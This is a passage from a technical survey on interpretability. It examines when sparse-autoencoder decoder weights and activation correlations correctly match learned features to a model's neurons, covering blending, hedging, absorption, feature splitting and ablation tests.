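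Another pair of features has an error of only 38. One copies the safety neuron and is active when safety warnings appear alone. The other has decoder weights of 0.85 on the chemistry neuron and 0.53 on the safety neuron. An analyst would label it "chemistry", because it is active on every chemistry token and no others.

Chemistry contributes nothing to the safety neuron but correlates with it at 0.375, so a correct dictionary would show an indirect correlation. The blended feature has a standardised weight of 0.61 on the safety neuron and a correlation of 0.51. Blending raises both measures, but it raises the weight much more, which removes most of the gap that would have let the analyst see that chemistry's correlation is indirect.

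Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, produced this error in a toy model with five concepts, of which two were present on average. The first concept was positively correlated with the other four. A dictionary with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. They started a second dictionary from the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and during training the features for the other four concepts each gained a positive component of the first. When they made the correlations negative, this component was negative. On a neuron, the negative component would look like a feature that lowers the activation, and an analyst could mistake it for suppression.

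In a larger model with 50 concepts and a true L0 of 11, a dictionary trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Good reconstruction at a low L0 is therefore no evidence that the weights are right. Blending affected every feature at an L0 of 5. It also occurred at an L0 of 18, but many features were still correct.

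To find a suitable L0 without knowing the concepts, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso project activations onto all the decoder directions. If each direction represents one concept, most projections should be close to zero, because most concepts are absent from any given token. Directions that blend concepts have larger projections. For $b$ tokens and $h$ features, the method computes all $bh$ values of $(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$, sorts them from largest to smallest, and uses the value at rank $nb$ as the score, with $n$ around $h/2$ for language models. The analyst trains dictionaries at several L0 settings and looks for the lowest score. The average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions works similarly.

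In the toy model, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For BatchTopK dictionaries with 32,768 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, it was lowest at an L0 of about 200–250. Classifiers that used only a few features also performed best near the point where the score began to rise sharply at low L0. Most of the open dictionaries surveyed had an L0 below 100.

The score is better at detecting L0 settings that are too low than ones that are too high, where it sometimes stays flat. There may also be no single correct L0, since at 750 some features in Gemma seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. The 200–250 range is for one layer of one model, so an analyst with a dictionary of MLP activations would need to repeat the search.

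### Too few features in the dictionary

Blending also occurs when a concept has no feature of its own. Other features correlated with the missing concept then include part of it, because reconstructing some of it reduces the squared error. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging.

For an on–off feature $i$ and a neuron that copies the missing concept $m$, the least-squares decoder weight is

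$$P(m \mid i\text{ on}) - P(m \mid i\text{ off})$$

if $i$ is the only feature in the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues trained dictionaries with one feature on two concepts. When the missing concept was present 20% of the time whether or not the first was, the difference was zero and the feature was correct. The dictionary's constant vector took in the missing concept instead, at a strength of 0.2. When the probabilities were 20% and 10%, the formula gives a weight of 0.1, and when they were 10% and 20%, it gives −0.1. The trained features had the corresponding positive and negative errors. A strong enough sparsity penalty removed the positive error but not the negative one. With a second feature, the dictionary learned both concepts correctly in each case.

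In one case, a missing concept occurs only with the first concept, in 20% of the first concept's appearances. The formula gives a ratio of 0.2 between the feature's component along the missing concept and its component along the first. In the experiment, the ratio was about 0.25 because the encoder also took in some of the missing concept.

Suppose the first concept is present on 25% of tokens and the encoder stays correct. The feature's correlation with the missing concept's neuron is then 0.40, and so is its standardised weight. If the dictionary had both features, the weight would be zero but the correlation would still be 0.40. Hedging moves the weight towards the correlation, as with neuron C when the dictionary lacked the chemistry feature. The two measures can therefore agree simply because a feature is missing, even when the residual term is small.

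Adding features to a trained dictionary can reveal hedging. Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to trained dictionaries and trained them on another 250 million tokens. They also gave the original dictionaries the same extra training without the new features. Hedging should make the old decoder directions lose whatever they had taken from the new ones, so the researchers measured how far the old directions moved within the space of the new ones and subtracted the movement expected for random directions. They tested dictionaries with 128 to 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2b. Hedging was much worse in those with 4,096 features or fewer, but some remained at 65,536.

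They also added one feature to a dictionary of 8,192 features, and it learned to respond to links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. Of the existing features, the one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links, lost the most weight in the new feature's direction. If the model had a neuron for stylesheets, the "rel" feature would have appeared to match it better before the addition than after.

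### General features that fail to fire

A wider dictionary has room for both a general concept and a specific one, but its features can still be wrong. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so a correct dictionary would activate both the "starts with S" feature and the "short" feature on it. Activations are sparser if the "short" feature includes the "starts with S" direction and the general feature stays off. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

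Let $\mathbf{g}$ be the direction of the general concept and $\mathbf{c}$ the direction of the specific one, both of length one and at right angles. The degree of absorption, $\delta$, runs from 0 to 1:

| | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | $\mathbf{g} - \delta\mathbf{c}$ | $\mathbf{g}$ |
| Specific feature | $\mathbf{c}$ | $\mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{g}$ |

When both concepts are present at strength 1, the general feature has an activation of $1-\delta$ and the specific feature has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is $(1-\delta)\mathbf{g} + \mathbf{c} + \delta\mathbf{g} = \mathbf{g} + \mathbf{c}$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The total activation is $2-\delta$, so a penalty on it favours full absorption. Keeping the decoder columns at length one, as Bricken and colleagues do, doesn't prevent this, because full absorption still lowers the total activation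 from 2 to 1.41, compared with 1 without the constraint.

These weights determine the effect on a neuron. Suppose a neuron copies the general concept, which is present on 25% of tokens. The specific concept is present on 5% of tokens, always together with the general one. If the decoder columns have length one, the two features relate to this neuron as follows.

| | Decoder weight | Standardised weight | Correlation |
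|---|---|---|---|
| General feature, no absorption | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| General feature, full absorption | 1 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Specific feature, no absorption | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Specific feature, full absorption | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The specific feature's correlation stays the same because the feature is active on the same tokens. Its weight rises, so an indirect correlation again looks like a direct contribution. The general feature's decoder weight stays at 1, but its correlation falls further as additional specific features absorb the concept. If they left the general feature active on only 5% of tokens, its correlation with the neuron would be 0.40.

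In that case the neuron detects the concept better than the feature does, and an auditor would be wrong to reject it for its low correlation. The auditor can check this by examining tokens on which the neuron is strongly active and the feature is off. Tokens that contain the concept are cases the feature missed, while unrelated tokens show that the neuron responds to more than the concept.

Chanin and colleagues found an example in a dictionary for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b. One feature was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's cosine with the "starts with S" direction was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first feature's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing the "starts with S" component from the "short" feature removed nearly all of that feature's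 effect on the model's spelling answer. A feature with a small decoder weight can therefore contribute a lot on the few tokens where it is active.

They found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of open ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. It also occurred in a toy model with TopK, which doesn't penalize total activation. Their measure counts only cases where the general feature is completely off and a single other feature dominates. In toy models where the general concept varied in strength, its feature was often weakly active rather than off. *SAEBench* (2025) extends the measure to these partial cases and to cases where several features share the absorption.

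Absorption gives the general feature a negative encoder weight on the specific concept but leaves its decoder unchanged. Hedging changes the encoder and decoder in about the same way. This difference helps tell the two apart, but encoder and decoder weights also differ in sound dictionaries, so a mismatch between them doesn't prove absorption.

Widening a dictionary tends to reduce hedging and increase absorption. Matryoshka dictionaries, which train each nested group of features to reconstruct the activations on its own, reduce absorption, but their small inner groups hedge more. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues gave the inner groups less weight in training. This improved several benchmark scores but did not eliminate either problem.

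### Several features for one neuron

A feature in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower features in a larger one, an effect known as feature splitting. For example, one Gemma dictionary has separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) argues that splitting also happens because some concepts occupy more than one dimension, so a dictionary with one direction per feature needs several features to cover them.

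Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 otherwise. Ten features divide those tokens equally, so each is active on 1% of all tokens. Their decoder directions are nearly parallel, and each has a weight of 0.9 on the neuron. Each feature's standardised weight is only 0.33 and its correlation with the neuron is only 0.30. Each feature therefore explains 9% of the neuron's variance, although together they explain all of it. The raw decoder weights identify the neuron correctly, while the standardised weights and correlations make every feature look weakly related to it.

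The remedy is to regress the neuron on the whole group. With $\mathbf{s}_G$ for the group's correlations with the neuron and $\Phi_G$ for the correlations among its features, the share of variance explained is

$$R_G^2 = \mathbf{s}_G^\top\,\Phi_G^{-1}\,\mathbf{s}_G$$

In the example this is 1, while the squared correlations add up to only 0.91 because features that are never active together have slightly negative correlations with each other. The calculation needs only the running totals already described, plus the products of activations within the group. It also works for absorption. In the earlier table, the general feature alone explains 75% of the neuron's variance, and the general and specific features together explain all of it.

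Choosing the group is harder. Chanin and colleagues added features one at a time to a classifier for each first letter and counted a split when the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by more than 0.03. The second feature for L raised it by about 0.08. An analyst can do the same with $R_G^2$, fitting on some documents and measuring on others, and stop when the gain becomes negligible. To find absorbing features, the analyst can take the tokens where the neuron is active but the group so far is not, and rank the remaining features by how much they add to the neuron there. The analyst should report the group's size with the result, since a large enough part of any good dictionary will reconstruct almost any neuron.

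Groups of features may also be more reproducible than their members. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features which change between training runs can still reflect the same low-dimensional space. For example, one run might learn two directions that match neurons A and B, while another learns $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.71, -0.71)$. No feature in the second run has a weight above 0.71 on either neuron, yet both pairs span the same plane. The share of a neuron's axis that a group covers is the squared length of the axis's unit vector after projection onto the group's span. This share is 1 for both A and B in each run, whereas ten random directions among 512 neurons would cover about 2% of an axis.

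*HiPACE* (2026) offers some evidence from interventions for treating related features as a group. It reports that changing activations along the directions for a general category and for its members had comparable effects on the model's scores for the category. The effect came from the space these directions share, so it can't be attributed to any single feature.

### Whether larger dictionaries keep general features

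Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that general features that break up as dictionaries grow reappear in still larger ones. If they didn't reappear, a match between a neuron and a general feature would depend on the dictionary's size. In their theory, a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic concepts, and larger dictionaries recover more of these concepts, starting with the most common, if the sparsity is suitable.

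In one study, researchers trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the directions in the dictionaries with 4,096 features had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. When features were matched by activation correlation instead, the figure was 60% for one model and 66% for the other.

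The researchers explain splitting with the example of pets, dogs and cats. A dictionary with one feature available for them learns a general pet feature. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature is active for all pets. With three, it can learn pet, dog and cat separately. Features for words starting with "a" followed this pattern. The best general feature was active on 96% of words starting with "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% in one with 2,048 features, and 95% in the largest. When they allowed the smaller dictionaries to have as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared, which suggests that excessive sparsity was the main cause.

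These results are encouraging, but they don't establish that neuron matches are stable. Peng and colleagues did not test neuron activations, and they name the residual stream as a next step. Matching features with a cosine of 0.7 can also have very different weights on the same neuron. If one has a decoder weight of 0.7, the other's could be anywhere from about 0 to 1.

Their theory also implies that decoder weights can be ambiguous even when a dictionary finds every concept. Suppose a specific concept with activation $z_c$ occurs only with a general one with activation $z_g$. For any $\lambda \geq 0$,

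$$z_g\mathbf{g} + z_c\mathbf{c} = (z_g + \lambda z_c)\,\mathbf{g} + z_c\,(\mathbf{c} - \lambda\mathbf{g})$$

The right side uses the same number of active features on the same tokens. TopK sparsity therefore doesn't favour $\lambda = 0$, although a penalty on total activation would. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the specific feature has a negative weight on the general concept's neuron, even though the specific concept has no effect on that neuron. This could explain why the feature for French poetry seemed to lower a neuron for French. The feature's correlation with the neuron would be the same for every $\lambda$, because changing $\lambda$ only rescales the feature's activation by a constant factor, through the length of its decoder column.

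Others, including Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, doubt that there is a fixed set of features to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries with about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of features were shared between random seeds. TopK dictionaries varied more than those trained with an L1 penalty. Peng and colleagues found that the share of directions matched across seeds fell as dictionaries grew, from 87% at 4,096 features to 54% at 32,768. These results are consistent with the theory if the less common features are the unstable ones, but auditors are often looking for rare features.

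### Retraining as a check

An analyst can test a match between a feature and a neuron by retraining the dictionary and checking whether the match reappears. Correlating activations on the same text is the best way to find the feature's counterpart in the new dictionary, because choosing it by decoder cosine would assume that the weights being tested are right. The analyst then compares the neuron's standardised weight, correlation and rank in each dictionary. If the feature has split into several, the comparison should use the whole group.

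Sparsity is the first setting to vary. If the weight on the neuron shrinks as you allow more active features, while the correlation changes little, the original match probably came from blending. Each setting needs a training run from scratch, or one that starts with a high L0 and lowers it. In the toy model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, a dictionary that started with an L0 of 2 never fully recovered when they raised it to the correct value of 11, but one that started at 20 did.

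Comparing dictionaries of different sizes tests for hedging and absorption. If a weight falls when the dictionary gains features, it was probably compensating for a concept the smaller dictionary lacked. If a general feature correlates more strongly with the neuron in a smaller or less sparse dictionary, it had probably lost some of its tokens to absorption in the original one.

Retraining with new seeds reveals solutions that training reached by chance. In the example with chemistry and safety warnings, a clean chemistry feature and a blended safety feature would give exactly the same error, so another seed could produce them instead. But new seeds can't reveal distortions that the loss favours every time. The dictionary that started from the correct five concepts still moved away from them, and the loss would favour the same change with a new seed at the same L0. Agreement between ten seeds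 at one sparsity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

Retraining the dictionary on different text can help with these errors, because blending follows the correlations in the training data. If chemistry and safety warnings rarely occur together in the new text, a chemistry feature is less likely to include the safety neuron. It is normal for some directions to have no match after retraining. Peng and colleagues found that between 26% and 59% of directions matched across dictionaries trained on different collections.

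A neuron match that disappears under these changes is unproven, but it may still be real. The distorted feature could be in the new dictionary, particularly if that dictionary is wider or sparser than the original. The analyst can then test the neuron on labelled examples of the concept, which requires neither dictionary.

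## Where the two measures have been compared

Bricken and colleagues made the fullest early comparison of weights and correlations in 2023, using a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They looked for neurons that matched four features from their dictionary of 4,096, then compared the dictionary with one from a second model. Later studies have mostly compared features with other features, where the two measures also give different results, often for the same reasons.

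### Four features and their nearest neurons

The four features respond to Arabic script, DNA sequences, base64 strings and Hebrew script. Bricken and colleagues chose them because a simple program can recognise each kind of text, so these features may not be typical of those in the dictionary.

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the Arabic feature. The feature's three largest decoder weights are all negative, and 27 neurons have weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value. A random direction over 512 neurons would have about 12 weights that large, so the feature is more concentrated than a random direction but still involves many neurons.

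Correlation is unlikely to identify the neurons with those negative weights. This model's neurons use ReLU, so a feature can't push a neuron's activation below zero. Suppose a feature is active on 0.13% of tokens, and a neuron whose average activation equals its standard deviation has zero activation on all of those tokens. The shift is about −1 standard deviation, so the formula for rare features gives a correlation of only −0.036. A neuron that becomes active with the feature can have a much larger shift, and so a much higher correlation.

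Neuron 489 has the highest correlation with the Arabic feature of any neuron, but it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part. It also has the highest correlation with the Hebrew feature, at 0.10. Bricken and colleagues point out that combining languages in one neuron makes sense for a network, because two languages seldom occur together. They also searched the neurons' strongest examples and found one neuron with a single Arabic example in its top 20, and none with Hebrew among its strongest examples.

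For the DNA feature, neither the neuron with the highest correlation, neuron 67, nor the one with the highest weight, neuron 227, is a good match. DNA is a tiny part of what activates neuron 67, and none of the strongest examples for neuron 227 contain DNA. The base64 feature's highest correlation is 0.18, with neuron 470, which also responds to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

The base64 and Hebrew features have correlations of 0.18 and 0.10 with their neurons, so they explain only 3% and 1% of the neurons' variance. A rare feature can have a correlation this low even with a neuron that responds strongly to it, so the strongest examples are important evidence. They support the researchers' conclusion that none of the four features is simply a neuron.

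### Whether standardised weights would help

Bricken and colleagues preferred correlation because, in a few cases in earlier experiments, the neuron most correlated with a feature seemed similar to it, but the neuron with the largest weight did not. They suggested that this might happen because neurons' activations have different scales.

If scale is the only problem, standardising the weights solves it, because this divides each weight by its neuron's standard deviation. As an invented example, suppose the DNA feature has a weight of 0.3 on neuron 227 and 0.15 on neuron 67, and the neurons' standard deviations are 1.2 and 0.4. The standardised weights are 0.25 and 0.375, so neuron 67 ranks first, as it does by correlation.

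Other features can still make the two rankings differ, even when they are inactive. DNA should be one of the easier cases, because the dictionary has only one feature for it, and no other feature is active by the end of a long DNA sequence. But without the features that usually raise a neuron, its activation is lower than it would otherwise be compared with other text. Suppose the DNA feature has an activation of 6, and other features contribute 0.9 to neuron 227 and 0.1 to neuron 67 on average. On DNA, neuron 227 rises by 6 × 0.3 − 0.9 = 0.9, or 0.75 standard deviations. Neuron 67 rises by 6 × 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.8, or 2 standard deviations. The DNA feature alone contributes 1.5 and 2.25 standard deviations, so the missing features reduce the rise more for neuron 227, because they contribute more to it on other text.

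Standardising also can't change the sign of a weight, so the three neurons with the largest weights for Arabic would still have negative weights. If neuron 489's weight turned out to be zero or negative, its positive correlation with the Arabic feature would have to come from other features or from the reconstruction error.

The objection about scale therefore applies to raw decoder weights but not standardised ones. A better argument for correlation is that it depends only on when and how strongly the feature is active. Blending and absorption can distort a feature's decoder weights even when it is active on the right tokens.

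### The same features in two models

Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random seed, and trained a dictionary on its activations. Comparing decoder weights between the two models would be meaningless, because neuron 5 in one does not correspond to neuron 5 in the other, so they compared output weights instead. A feature's output weights are how much one unit of its activation changes the model's score for each possible next token. They estimated these weights by multiplying the feature's direction by the MLP's second matrix and by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores, approximating the normalisation step in between.

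The Arabic feature had an activation correlation of 0.91 with the closest feature in the second, separately trained model. The correlations for the DNA, base64 and Hebrew features were 0.92, 0.85 and 0.92. By contrast, the Hebrew feature had a correlation of no more than 0.10 with any neuron in its own model.

The output weights of the two Arabic features correlate at only 0.23. Both features strongly raise the scores of Arabic tokens, but most tokens in the vocabulary are not Arabic, and their weights are small and look like noise. Bricken and colleagues attribute these small weights to interference between features in superposition.

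This noise can make the correlation low even when two features raise the same tokens. Suppose two features each raise the same 150 tokens by 10 units, in a vocabulary of 50,000, and every weight also includes independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The shared part has a variance of about 150/50,000 × 10² = 0.3, so the correlation is about 0.3/1.3 = 0.23. If the features raised only one token, the shared variance would be 0.002, and chance could easily make the correlation negative.

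Another pair of features shows a similar pattern. Both respond to abbreviations such as "pone" (for the journal PLOS ONE) in citations and predict the full stop that follows. Their activations correlate at 0.98, but their output weights correlate negatively. The full stop is the only token with a high output weight in both models. The remaining weights may not matter, because other parts of the model already make those tokens unlikely.

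The remedy that Bricken and colleagues propose is attribution similarity. On each token $t$, they multiply the feature's activation by its output weight for the token that actually comes next:

$$a_i(t) = f_i(t)\,v_{i,\,\mathrm{next}(t)}$$

Here $v_{i,w}$ is feature $i$'s output weight for token $w$. These scores are then correlated between two features over a random sample of tokens. Weights on tokens that never come next while the feature is active have no effect on the result. The score is a substitute for ablating every feature on every token, and it takes less compute.

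Attribution similarity agreed closely with activation correlation, so Bricken and colleagues considered activation correlation a good stand-in for both. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the attribution score is zero wherever the feature is off, and so two features that are never active together can't have a high attribution similarity. Features that were active together also usually helped predict the same tokens, which is the more informative result.

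Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) report a related result in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, which compares the changes in a model's output from removing each of two features. If the output depends linearly on the activations, the similarity of these changes is the features' activation similarity multiplied by the cosine between their effects on the output, so it can never exceed the activation similarity. For the Arabic pair, the product would be roughly 0.91 × 0.23 = 0.21. Attribution similarity can be much higher because it leaves out most of the noise. A one-layer model is close to linear in this sense, but in a deeper model a feature's effect can depend on what else is in the text, so activation correlation may be a worse substitute there.

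Across the whole dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its closest counterpart in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Part of this gap could arise because each feature has thousands of possible counterparts and each neuron has only 512.

### How many features are close to a single neuron

In the replication described earlier, which used 16,384 features and 2,048 neurons, Nanda estimated how common close matches are. For each feature except the very rare ones, Nanda squared the decoder weights and calculated what share of the total came from the largest weight and from the next nine.

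About 3.9% of the features were close to a single neuron, which Nanda defined as the largest weight making up more than 35% of the total and the next nine together less than 10%. Another 4.0% depended mainly on a group of up to about ten neurons. In the remaining 92.1%, the ten largest weights together made up less than 35% of the total. This surprised Nanda, who had expected many features to use only a few neurons.

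These categories are broad. A share of 35% corresponds to a cosine of only 0.59 between the feature's direction and the neuron's axis, so features in the single-neuron group need not be near-copies of a neuron. A feature with 30% of the total in its ten largest weights would count as "dense" but is far from random, since the ten largest weights of a random direction over 2,048 neurons would make up about 5%.

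Nanda's second measure was kurtosis, which is high when a few of a feature's weights are much larger than the rest. Excess kurtosis is zero on average for a random direction and about 2,045 for a direction along one neuron's axis. Almost all features were above the random level, and the highest reached about 1,700, which corresponds to a largest weight of around 0.95. The neuron axes therefore matter even for features that use many neurons. Nanda also noted that training may add noise to the weights, in which case the true features would involve fewer neurons.

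Both measures use raw weights, so they show how many neurons a feature uses but not whether it dominates any of them. Counting features also treats rare and common ones equally, even though features that match neurons can make up a large share of a dictionary's activity, as in Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders.

A behaviour can also depend on few neurons even if most learned features involve many neurons. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features for tracing the computation behind a model's behaviour.

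### Decoder cosines and shared activity

Decoder cosines take much less computation than correlations, so many researchers use them to compare features from different dictionaries of the same model. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask tested whether this is reasonable for dictionaries trained on the residual streams of GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M. They compared decoder cosines with masked cosine similarity, a measure of shared activity from Bricken and colleagues. This measure is the larger of two cosines between the features' activations, one computed over the tokens that activate the first feature and the other over the tokens that activate the second.

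Bussmann and Leask report a high correlation between the two measures for similar features, but give no figure. This is weaker support for decoder cosines than it may seem, because masked similarity can be much higher than activation correlation. If one feature has a constant activation on 10% of tokens and a narrower feature has a constant activation on a tenth of those, their cosine on the narrower feature's tokens is 1, but their activation correlation over all tokens is only 0.30. The comparison also leaves out less similar features, where the two measures are most likely to disagree.

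The comparison used decoder directions because these determine what a feature adds to later computation, while encoder weights also adjust for interference. This is a reason to use the decoder when comparing features' effects, but not when comparing what activates them.

Bussmann and Leask also tested whether decoder cosines predict how reconstruction changes when each feature of a 1,536-feature dictionary is added to a 768-feature one. A new feature should improve reconstruction if the smaller dictionary lacks it and worsen it if the smaller dictionary already has something similar. Of the 657 features whose highest cosine with the smaller dictionary was 0.7 or less, 628 improved reconstruction. Of the 879 with a higher cosine, 598 made it worse. The threshold therefore predicted the result for 80% of features, but this figure somewhat overstates its accuracy because they chose 0.7 partly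 from these results.

Decoder cosines are also the basis of a consistency score from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They call it the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC, but it doesn't use activations. It pairs up the features of two dictionaries, one to one, so that the average absolute cosine between their decoder directions is as high as possible, and reports that average:

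$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big|\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

where $m$ is the number of features in each dictionary and $\pi$ is the pairing. An analyst who took the name literally might think that a score of 0.80 meant that the features' activations correlate at 0.80.

Song and colleagues found an average decoder cosine of about 0.80 between paired features in TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features, trained on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. The average was 0.51 for pairs in the rarest group of features and 0.96 for those in the most common group. The researchers also had a language model describe each feature and rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7, and those with the highest averaged 8.3. Descriptions depend on what activates a feature, so this is indirect evidence that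 pairs with higher decoder cosines tend to have more similar activations.

Features can be correct even when the score is low. In a synthetic test with 80 true concepts and 160 learned features, the average cosine with the true concepts was 0.95, but the score between dictionaries was only 0.77. Each concept had several good matches, and different training runs learned different ones. Song and colleagues also caution that consistent features can still misrepresent the model.

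*Beyond SAEs* (2026) provides a more direct comparison, using dictionaries for the image model CLIP. For one type of dictionary, the researchers paired features from different seeds by decoder cosine. The average cosine was 0.69, but the average activation correlation was only 0.28. These averages changed little, to 0.64 and 0.29, when the researchers instead paired features by their activity on images. The types of dictionary they tested ranked in the same order under both ways of pairing.

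Other studies also find that different methods can choose the same pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues found almost the same matched features whether they took each feature's nearest neighbour or required one-to-one pairs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that encoder and decoder weights can identify the same partner even when the cosines are only moderate. Agreement on a match is therefore not evidence that the matched features are similar.

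Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, even when a dictionary reconstructs everything perfectly, two features can have identical decoder directions and never be active together, or have orthogonal ones and always be active together. The base64 features with similar decoder directions come close to the first case. Two of them predict mostly the same tokens, but one responds mainly to letters and the other to digits.

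### Superposition and correlations between neurons

Superposition could explain why neurons matched less well than features across the two transformers. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that superposition can lower correlations between two networks' neurons even when the networks represent exactly the same features.

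The soft matching score compares the neurons of two networks. Each neuron in one network has a fixed amount of matching weight, which is divided among the neurons of the other. The score is the highest weighted average correlation that any such division can achieve. If the networks have the same number of neurons, this equals the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

Suppose the features are uncorrelated and equally variable. If each neuron in the first network represents one feature and each neuron in the second mixes $n$ features equally, two neurons that share a feature have a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. If the neurons in both networks mix features in pairs, but the pairs differ, a neuron's best match may share only one of its two features, which gives a correlation of 0.5.

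To test this, Longon and colleagues trained small networks to represent 64 features with 8, 16 or 32 neurons. They trained two networks of each size from different seeds, then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network. With 16 and 32 neurons, the score rose sharply when they compared the autoencoders' features instead of the neurons. With 8 neurons it fell, possibly because the two networks had represented few of the same features. They also compared trained dictionaries with untrained ones of the same size, to check that more units or sparser activations alone did not raise the score.

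In real image classifiers, using features increased the score in both layers tested in a vision transformer and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but decreased it in an intermediate layer of ResNet50. Longon and colleagues suggest that the features in that intermediate layer may be simple enough to need little superposition, so errors from the dictionary outweigh the benefit. They can't observe how real networks arrange their features, so the increases could also come from structure the autoencoders created.

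The same formula applies to a feature and a neuron within one network. If a neuron mixes $n$ uncorrelated features equally, its correlation with each is $1/\sqrt{n}$, even if the dictionary is perfect. The base64 feature's correlation of 0.18 would therefore correspond to a neuron that mixes about 31 features, and the Hebrew feature's 0.10 to one that mixes 100. These equivalents are only rough because real features differ in how much they vary.

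### When weights and correlations agree

Suppose each feature uses $m$ neurons equally and positively, $n$ features use each neuron, and the features are uncorrelated with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. A feature's decoder weight on each of its neurons is then $1/\sqrt{m}$, which depends on how many neurons the feature uses. Each neuron's standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{n/m}$, so the standardised weight and the correlation are both $1/\sqrt{n}$ and so depend on how many features use the neuron.

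| Neurons per feature | Features per neuron | Decoder weight | Standardised weight | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

All three measures agree when $m$ and $n$ are equal, but the two can't be equal on average in a dictionary with more features than neurons. With 4,096 features and 512 neurons, the average number of features per neuron is eight times the average number of neurons per feature. In this simple model, correlations are smaller than decoder weights by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8. Even if each feature used only one neuron, its correlation with that neuron would be 0.35. With a threshold of 0.7 for both measures, every feature would then pass by weight and fail by correlation.

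Standardised weights avoid this problem. They differ from correlations mainly when features that affect the same neuron occur together, as with chemistry and safety warnings, so the two measures can agree for one neuron and disagree for another in the same layer. For features rarely active alongside others, the two measures should usually give similar results, so a large difference is a reason to check the reconstruction error and to look for neurons that are much more active on other text.

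## Testing a match by intervention

A standardised weight and a correlation can both identify a neuron that has no part in the feature's effect on the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a simple case that applies to neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, but later computation uses only the second. A feature that tracks their shared activation has a correlation of 1, a decoder weight of 0.71 and a standardised weight of 1 for each neuron. Setting the first neuron to zero would not change the output, while setting the second to zero would remove the feature's whole effect.

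More text can't separate the two neurons if they keep rising and falling together. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the model, no statistic from ordinary text determines the effect of changing activations to combinations that the text doesn't produce. This applies to decoder weights too, because a dictionary learns them from the same activations. To find out whether a neuron carries a feature's effect, an analyst has to change an activation and run the rest of the model.

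### Ablating the neuron

Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a fixed value, usually zero or the neuron's average over a dataset. The average is often safer, because zero may be an unusual value for the neuron. The analyst also needs a number $m$ that measures the behaviour of interest, such as the model's score for the right next word minus its score for a wrong one. The effect of feature $i$ on this number is

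$$T_i = m(\mathbf{x}) - m(\mathbf{x} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Subtracting $f_i\mathbf{d}_i$ removes the feature's contribution and leaves everything else in the activation vector alone, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The analyst then measures the same effect with neuron $k$ ablated in both runs. If $T_{i\setminus k}$ is the effect that remains, the share that passes through the neuron is

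$$C_{ik} = 1 - \frac{T_{i\setminus k}}{T_i}$$

The ratio is unstable when $T_i$ is small, so it is best to average both effects over many texts where the feature is active before dividing. A share near 1 confirms that the feature acts through this neuron. A share near 0 counts against the match, unless other neurons are compensating for the loss. The shares for randomly chosen neurons from the same layer provide a baseline.

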